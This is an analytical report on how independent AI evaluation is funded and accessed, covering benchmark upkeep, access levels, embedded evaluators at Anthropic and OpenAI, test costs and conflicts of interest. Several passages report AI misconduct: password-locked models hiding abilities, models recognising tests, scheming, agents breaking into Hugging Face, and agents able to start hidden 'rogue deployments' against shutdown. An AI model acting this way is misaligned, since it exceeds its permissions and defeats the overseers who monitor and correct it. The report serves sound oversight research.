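Open Philanthropy's 2023 call favoured new benchmarks, because every project had to create a set of tasks and report the results of at least one agent on them. Teams that only wanted to repair an existing benchmark, or to check whether its scores were meaningful, could not apply. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call was broader and included more rigorous measurements on leading benchmarks, such as better human baselines. One result is the Stanford project on less distorted measurement. Even so, little grant money has gone specifically to maintaining existing benchmarks.

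The list of grants makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it is, because general support also pays for maintenance. METR used its own staff to repair dozens of tasks in its 2026 suite. AISI has a government budget and is already planning a new version of Zero Energy that fixes the set-up error and tests models from both inside and outside the network. University teams are probably in a harder position, because their grants last for a fixed period and they may have neither money nor staff to maintain a benchmark once the grants end.

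Researchers outside the funders' programmes also seem to update benchmarks rarely. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.7 percent of the benchmarks in their review improved on an older version, though this understates upkeep because they excluded papers that made only minor changes. Evaluation Cards include an optional field for whether anyone still maintains a benchmark, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. A reader who finds a score there cannot easily tell whether the test is out of date.

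Foundations could help by reserving part of each grant to pay for harder tasks, checks for cheating and proper records after a test's release. In the example above, $200,000 of upkeep bought six more useful months at about $33,000 each, well under half the monthly cost of the original benchmark. That saving depends on whether designers can add hard enough tasks quickly. If models go from failing every run to passing every run as abruptly as they did on Zero Energy, updating an old test may cost nearly as much as building a new one.

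## Can money buy access to the models?

Outsiders learn little from a good test if they cannot run it on the model they are worried about. So far, money has not directly bought them permission to do so. AI companies have granted access voluntarily, most generously after a serious incident in the summer of 2026, and donors have mainly paid the people who use it. Grants could also fund ways to make access safer for companies to give, but the most ambitious of these are not yet ready for frontier models.

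### What each level of access allows

Evaluators' conclusions depend heavily on what a company lets them use and see. The table lists types of access, from those any customer can get to those usually reserved for employees.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | What ordinary users can get from the model; a refusal does not show that it lacks an ability |
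| Model without safeguards | A "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests | What the model can do, including harmful tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | A better estimate of its full ability, including abilities it does not normally show |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes while working out its answer | Whether it noticed the test, cheated or planned to deceive, if the text reflects its real reasoning |
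| Weights and activations | The numbers that make up the model, and its internal states as it runs | Signs of knowledge or intentions that do not appear in its answers |
| Training information | Training data, rewards and intermediate versions | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour |
| Staff and internal records | Interviews, messages, logs and incident reports | How the company really uses the model, and whether it follows its own rules |

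Fine-tuning matters because a model can have abilities that prompts do not reveal. Coefficient Giving cites an experiment on models that researchers had "locked" so that they performed badly without a password. Fine-tuning efficiently restored the hidden abilities. In its 2025 call, the funder still wanted research on which levels of access each test requires and which are merely useful.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. One problem with this is that models recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that it also comes too late to catch a misaligned model that tampers with its successor inside the company. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

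Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that evaluators check four claims about scheming: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and that somebody would notice if it reasoned about subversion. An evaluator can test the second claim with a model and a computing budget, but the other three require training records, internal logs and reasoning traces, which only the company has.

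### From pilot tests to the Frontier Risk Report

METR had very limited access for its informal pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, and later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It never tested the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better than the versions METR had used.

This access did not immediately lead to more. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed it had.

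Access had improved by 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the candidates for release. The testers included METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The company presented these tests as a supplement to its own, and no law required them.

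The Frontier Risk Report of early 2026 went considerably further, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI giving METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

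METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Some of the most useful evidence, however, could not have come from tests. METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of them could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained this written reasoning to look legible. Both pieces of information supported METR's view that reading the models' reasoning was probably a workable way to monitor them. According to METR, the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

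METR's donors paid for this work but did not pay the companies to take part. The EU's AI Office did not yet have the power to request access, and the Hugging Face incident was months away. The companies' reasons for taking part are therefore less clear than in the later cases. METR's years of donor-funded research had probably made the companies willing to trust it. If so, money helped indirectly and slowly.

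### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but leaves some material out of the public versions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the August 2026 report. The examples withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

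They still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or training were good. Limited capability stops being reassuring as soon as models improve, whereas strong safeguards may still work. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and been too confident about how long it would hold.

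METR's reviewers did not have especially deep access and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. Even so, the public has to trust METR's account of what the withheld examples show.

METR had much more information for a second review, of the automation of AI research, published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. Anthropic had also reported that those models had not reached its early-warning threshold, which is part of its safety commitments. METR publicly questioned that judgement and considers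 it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident and the dispute over publication

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. They were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

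Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's. With more days on site, people could have read more of the material themselves, but only OpenAI could grant those days.

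OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Because future investigations would depend on companies' consent, OpenAI could have this effect without threatening anyone.

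The incident also increased public pressure on the whole industry. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings about AI drew lawmakers' attention. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary promise AI companies made to President Trump later that month, does not specify how independent evaluation should work.

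The promises were harder to put into a contract. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be a real drawback in a field with so few experienced people.

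Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

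These replies do not fully settle the dispute, because the information companies most want to protect can also be the best evidence about a model's risks. Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

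### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced employee-like access for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

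Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted information. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter, since METR relied on information about it for one of the main arguments in its Frontier Risk Report. UA.News instead describes these as categories that Anthropic can redact, which would hinder METR much less.

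Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
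- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It also cites its September promise and the White House Accord. The timing suggests that public pressure after the summer's incidents was a major cause of the change, along with Amodei's own support for the idea. Reuters reported on the negotiations only after the talks had shifted, so its story cannot have caused the change.

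METR needed money to use this access, but the amount is modest by the field's current standards. Even if all six METR employees earned the highest salary METR has advertised, $503,000, they would cost about $3 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August. METR could have afforded such a team before October if a company had agreed to give it this access.

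### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal, verbally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being faulted for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three researchers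 wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, and that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

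Neither side has published enough evidence to show who is right. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the two did not stop working together. But the dismissals could affect evaluators' access. An evaluator who is allowed to interview staff will learn less if the staff think speaking frankly could get them fired, and no grant to the evaluator can remove that fear.

### OpenAI's four agreements

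On 16 November OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI describes them as a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to some of the researchers responsible.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
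|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
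| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers a single run and is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how the restrictions affected its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. But it can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI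 declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and to their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

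The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap in public reporting, because these models can do harm before the public knows they exist. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so somebody with authority over the company will see them. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, and that the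 company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

The agreements fall short of the promise but give outsiders more than they had a year earlier, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, but makes an exception for Goodfire, whose role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

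Several pressures pushed OpenAI toward these agreements. Anthropic had already made a similar promise, the Hugging Face incident had damaged OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company the same week, citing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably did not cause the agreements, since OpenAI had written in October that it was already completing them. Donations presumably helped Transluce, a nonprofit, work without payment from OpenAI, but there is no sign that they persuaded the company to invite outsiders in.

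### What grants can buy

Funders can still make it easier for a company to grant access. The cheapest way is to pay lawyers and experienced evaluators to write standard contract terms, so that small organisations don't have to negotiate each contract from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard on minimum operating conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter with similar demands. Companies can still refuse these terms, but a template makes it easier to see which protections a contract lacks.

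Legal protection mainly helps people who test models through the public interface. A researcher who tries to get around a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Under a "safe harbour", the company promises not to punish research done in good faith. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving listed legal frameworks and liability protections among the things it wanted to support. Companies could make this promise now, and the direct cost would be mostly legal work. But it would not give researchers access to unreleased models or protect a company's own employees, who may know more than any outsider.

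Secure facilities address the fear of theft. An evaluator that holds sensitive information needs controlled computers, strong access rules and staff to watch for intruders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models, and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure systematically. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Embedded evaluators avoid part of the problem by using the company's offices and equipment, which also saves donors money, but the company then controls the computers on which outsiders investigate it.

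Coefficient Giving wanted to know how outside testing could continue at the higher security levels that the research institute RAND has defined for AI companies. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs and untrustworthy insiders, and one at level 4 should also withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Either level is hard to maintain while giving a visiting evaluator broad access, so some researchers hope to avoid giving direct access at all.

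One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator loads an encrypted test. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, so both sides can check that it is the program they agreed on. The test then runs on the model inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

This protects both sides, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes as essential for testing proprietary systems. An evaluator has good reason to hide its questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the sealed area. OpenMined had built a proof of concept by early 2025, before it received its $10.9 million grant. Running a frontier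 model this way is much harder, partly because such a model needs many processors working together.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator does not have to trust special hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to its model:

c = Commit(W, r)

The company first computes c = Commit(W, r), where W is the model's weights and r is a random number that prevents anyone from learning about W from c. The company cannot later swap in different weights without changing c. It then runs a question x through the model, reports the answer y, and produces a proof that it knows some W and r for which c = Commit(W, r) and y = f(W, x), where f is the calculation the model performs. Anyone can check the proof without seeing W.

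In this simple form, the method protects the company better than the evaluator, because the company has to see the question. It also proves only that the answer came from the committed weights, not that the company uses those weights in its products or its own research. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model normally, which would make long agent tests especially expensive. Coefficient Giving also lists homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. This could hide the evaluator's questions from the company, but it too is extremely slow for large models.

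Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that such methods would need "significant breakthroughs". It did not know what they would cost for frontier models, what hardware a trillion-parameter model would require, or how they could handle models that use outside tools. The $615,000 grant to Daniel Kang's group in Illinois is therefore better understood as funding for research than as payment for a service that evaluators can soon use.

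Even a perfect enclave would replace only some kinds of access. Evaluators could use it to measure how a model scores on a hacking test, but not to learn what a worried employee would say in an interview or whether managers ignored an alarm. For the price of OpenMined's grant, a foundation could pay six embedded evaluators at METR's top salary for about three and a half years. But if the enclave works, a company could use it with many evaluators, including those it would never allow inside its offices.

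## Are people or computing the scarcer resource?

Evaluators who have permission to test a model still need staff to design the test and computing power to run it. For most tests with published costs, running the model is the cheaper part. Beth Barnes says that METR now lacks people rather than money. Computing matters more when an agent has to run expensive experiments of its own, or when evaluators want a precise result from very long tasks.

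### METR's staff and the work it takes on

METR had about 30 employees in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and Business Standard later put the number at around 35. The six who work inside Anthropic are about a sixth of the organisation. Teams of that size at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would need 24 people, more than two-thirds of METR's staff.

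Some critics think six people are too few even for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the arrangement but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Gyges (2026) also argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to be a real check on the company.

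The shortage affects ordinary tests too. METR's 2026 job advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 to engineers who connect new models to METR's software, run the tests and look for errors in the records. METR wrote in the advert that it did not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that regulators would need before giving them a formal role.

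Barnes had earlier told potential donors that the main limit on METR's research was how fast it could hire excellent researchers and engineers. AI companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training, so METR needs people who could otherwise work at those companies. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a nonprofit it can't also offer shares.

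Donations helped METR hire some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time in the first half of 2026. Still, growing from about 30 people to 35 is slow for an organisation with so much new funding. Hiring also takes time from existing staff, who may have to set work tests, hold several interviews and supervise a trial of about two days for each serious candidate.

Figures for other evaluators are harder to find, though Vals AI is about as large as METR. Britain's AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It still needed outside help to build Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Training programmes such as MATS should increase the supply of beginners, but only some will choose evaluation, and learning to supervise a large test takes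 years.

### Does METR take people from other safety work?

Hiring more evaluators achieves less if the recruits leave equally useful jobs. In an online discussion, Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined, and that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work. A critic replied by naming 14 employees who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise.

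Barnes admitted overstating the claim at first, but answered that several of the 14 had come straight from university or from jobs outside technical safety, and named about 30 experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic. Critics accepted that METR had taken far fewer people than the large AI companies. But some critics valued entrepreneurs, generalists and good communicators more than technical researchers, and thought METR and Apollo had attracted more of the field's people than anyone except those companies.

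Barnes is probably right about the scale, since METR is so small. The remaining disagreement is about what each recruit would have done otherwise. METR adds to independent testing when it hires someone who would have joined an AI company's safety team, but it may not if that person would have started a new evaluation group.

### What a test costs to run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The same sum would pay one engineer at the bottom of METR's advertised salary range for about seven weeks. The paper has 31 authors. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a later version of the leaderboard's data and finds that testing one agent on eight of its benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800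 in model usage fees.

Long hacking tests cost more, but still little compared with staff. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If the average run cost about the same as the median, the 23 successful runs cost around $6,700 in total. AISI took five months to build the range, and in that time one engineer on METR's lowest advertised salary would earn about $119,000. AISI may pay less, but several people worked on the range.

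These prices do not show what it would cost to find the limit of a model's ability. On its older range, The Last Ones, AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens and averages the results of 10 runs. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, those 10 runs would cost at most $2,300 for each model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a larger budget might let a model get further.

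Computing becomes a serious expense when the task itself requires it. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, its limit of $10,000 per run had to cover both the agents' experiments and the cost of running the agents. The $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for computing would cover 60 runs at that limit, or about 3,500 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at the median cost.

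### Precise scores need more tasks

Evaluators also have to decide how precise a result they need. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 50 percent, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it to 5 points takes 400 tasks and costs four times as much. The next table shows the cost of both test sizes at three of the prices above, with one run per task.

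| Kind of task | Cost per run | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short agent task, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $2 | $200 | $800 |
| Long hacking task, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy | $168 | $16,800 | $67,200 |
| AI research task, at METR's spending limit | $10,000 | $1 million | $4 million |

For short tasks, the extra computing costs almost nothing, but somebody has to write 300 more tasks, and they must be reasonably different from one another. Ten versions of the same puzzle give much less information than ten separate puzzles, so if many tasks are similar, the true margin is wider than the formula suggests.

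Rerunning old tasks is a poor substitute for writing new ones. A hypothetical model might always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and have an even chance on each of the rest, much as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. Running 100 such tasks six times each costs six times as much as running them once, but it cuts the margin of error only from 9.8 to 8.3 points. Even with unlimited repeats, the margin would stay at about 8 points, because the evaluator would still be using only 100 tasks to estimate how the model does on similar ones.

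Zero Energy is an extreme case. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on that network, which cost around $2,000 in total. The results are strong evidence that it would succeed there at least 78 percent of the time, but they provide little evidence of how often it would break into a differently designed network. A second network could take people months to build.

METR's results show how much new tasks can help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that was probably noise from limited data. With the larger 2026 task suite, the estimate was similar but the upper limit fell to about 12 hours.

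AISI's free tool optstop keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. This reduces the computing evaluators need for a given set of tasks, but it does not provide harder or more varied ones.

### Human baselines get expensive as tasks get longer

The cost of comparing models with people rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. If three people each attempt 100 eight-hour tasks at $100 an hour, the human baseline costs $240,000. With 80-hour tasks, it costs $2.4 million.

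Both figures are probably too low, because people often fail at long tasks. In METR's longer tasks, about half of the attempts failed. At that rate, an evaluator who wanted three successes per task would pay nearly twice as much, assuming failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

Specialists can also charge far more than $100 an hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That implies a rate of about $300 an hour. At that rate, the baseline for 80-hour tasks would cost $7.2 million before counting any failures.

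Even a donor willing to pay this would have to find the people. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks, at 80 hours per attempt, add up to 24,000 hours of work. An evaluator would need about 150 qualified people working full-time to finish in a month. A smaller group would take longer, and models might be close to saturating the test by the time it finished.

However, an evaluator can reuse a human baseline for every new model but must pay for computing each time. A test of 100 tasks at $168 per run would have to cover more than 140 models before computing cost as much as the $2.4 million baseline. At METR's limit of $10,000 per run, computing would cost more than the baseline by the third model. Tests in which agents do expensive research are therefore the main case where a shortage of computing could matter more than a shortage of people.

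Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task would take instead of timing people doing it, as METR did for most of the longest tasks in its 2026 suite. They can also ask experts about the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on Anthropic's tests for the company to rule out that the model had reached one of its capability thresholds, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. They said no. Such a survey costs little, but as the METR researcher notes, outsiders have good reason to distrust employees' opinions of their own company's model.

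### Can AI agents do the evaluators' work?

Ordinary software has already made evaluators more productive. Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time from weeks to hours. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. AI agents could help further by writing tasks, fixing broken ones and reading the records.

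AI models are not yet good at designing tests, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful in November. But the designs are getting better. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Passing METR's bar evidently did not make a design useful to its staff, but another year of similar progress might produce designs they can use.

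METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. In the experiment on training a small language model, it estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for six models, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder. The best of the six, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the strongest models, so the figures are probably out of date. Designing an evaluation is also a different job, though it too requires good ideas and a lot of trial and error.

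Mercor, which helps train and test AI agents, spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). This is weak evidence that agents can replace evaluators, because Mercor's business depends on human experts, whose fees may not count as salaries, and the company does much more than test models for danger.

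The work that agents cannot do limits how much they can help. If they took over 60 percent of the hours in an evaluation and needed no supervision, the same staff could run 2.5 times as many evaluations, or ten times as many if agents took over 90 percent. The gain would be smaller because people have to check what the agents do. If agents become good at inventing tests, evaluators will have many more to run, and computing could become the scarcer resource.

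### What free model use does to an evaluator's choices

Because AI companies give METR free use of their models, an automated test that uses billions of tokens may cost it almost nothing in fees, while a human baseline or a study of how much a model helps people still requires cash and staff. An evaluator with free access has a reason to prefer automated tests even when a study with people would be more informative, and less reason to look for tests that use fewer tokens.

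Free use can also affect which models an evaluator tests. If one company offers free tokens and another charges the list price, studying the first company's models in depth is cheaper. Evaluators without free use may have to stick to short tasks. A university team could easily afford $800 to test an agent on the leaderboard's benchmarks, but 100 research runs at $10,000 each would cost more than Princeton's entire $863,000 grant from Open Philanthropy.

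METR could probably do most of its work without the discount. A time-horizon measurement takes roughly 1,000 runs. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the bill would be $168,000 per model. That is a high guess, since the tasks often take people only minutes. METR's donors could cover that amount for dozens of models.

Evaluators may find the free tokens harder to give up as agents take over more of their work. An evaluator that relied on a company's models to write its software and read its records would have less capacity for that work if the company withdrew access. It could pay for another developer's models, but it would first have to check that they did the work equally well.

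## Does the payer change what evaluators find or publish?

Nobody has shown that an AI company bought a favourable finding from an outside evaluator. But there is good evidence that companies have had early access to the questions in a test they paid for, and have tested many versions of a model privately and published only one score. A randomised trial in another industry found that auditors report far more honestly when the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them.

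A payer can influence testing by choosing the subject, seeing the questions before competitors do, or controlling what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator may also soften a report because it hopes for more work, or because it shares friends, former colleagues or investments with the company. Only some of these pressures depend on a fee. METR took no payment for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, yet it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

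### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was paying for the project. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and software could check the answers. The best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2 percent. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. A month later, a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

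OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch ran its own test.

A developer can benefit from having a test even if it never trains on it. It can try each new version of a model on the real questions, find out which prompts and computing budgets work best, and decide when to announce a result. Other developers did not have this opportunity.

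When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10 percent, less than half what OpenAI, its client, had reported. Much of the gap probably has innocent causes. Epoch thought OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said the released version was a different model. Still, the public had only OpenAI's figure for four months. OpenAI's money did not stop Epoch from then publishing an unwelcome result.

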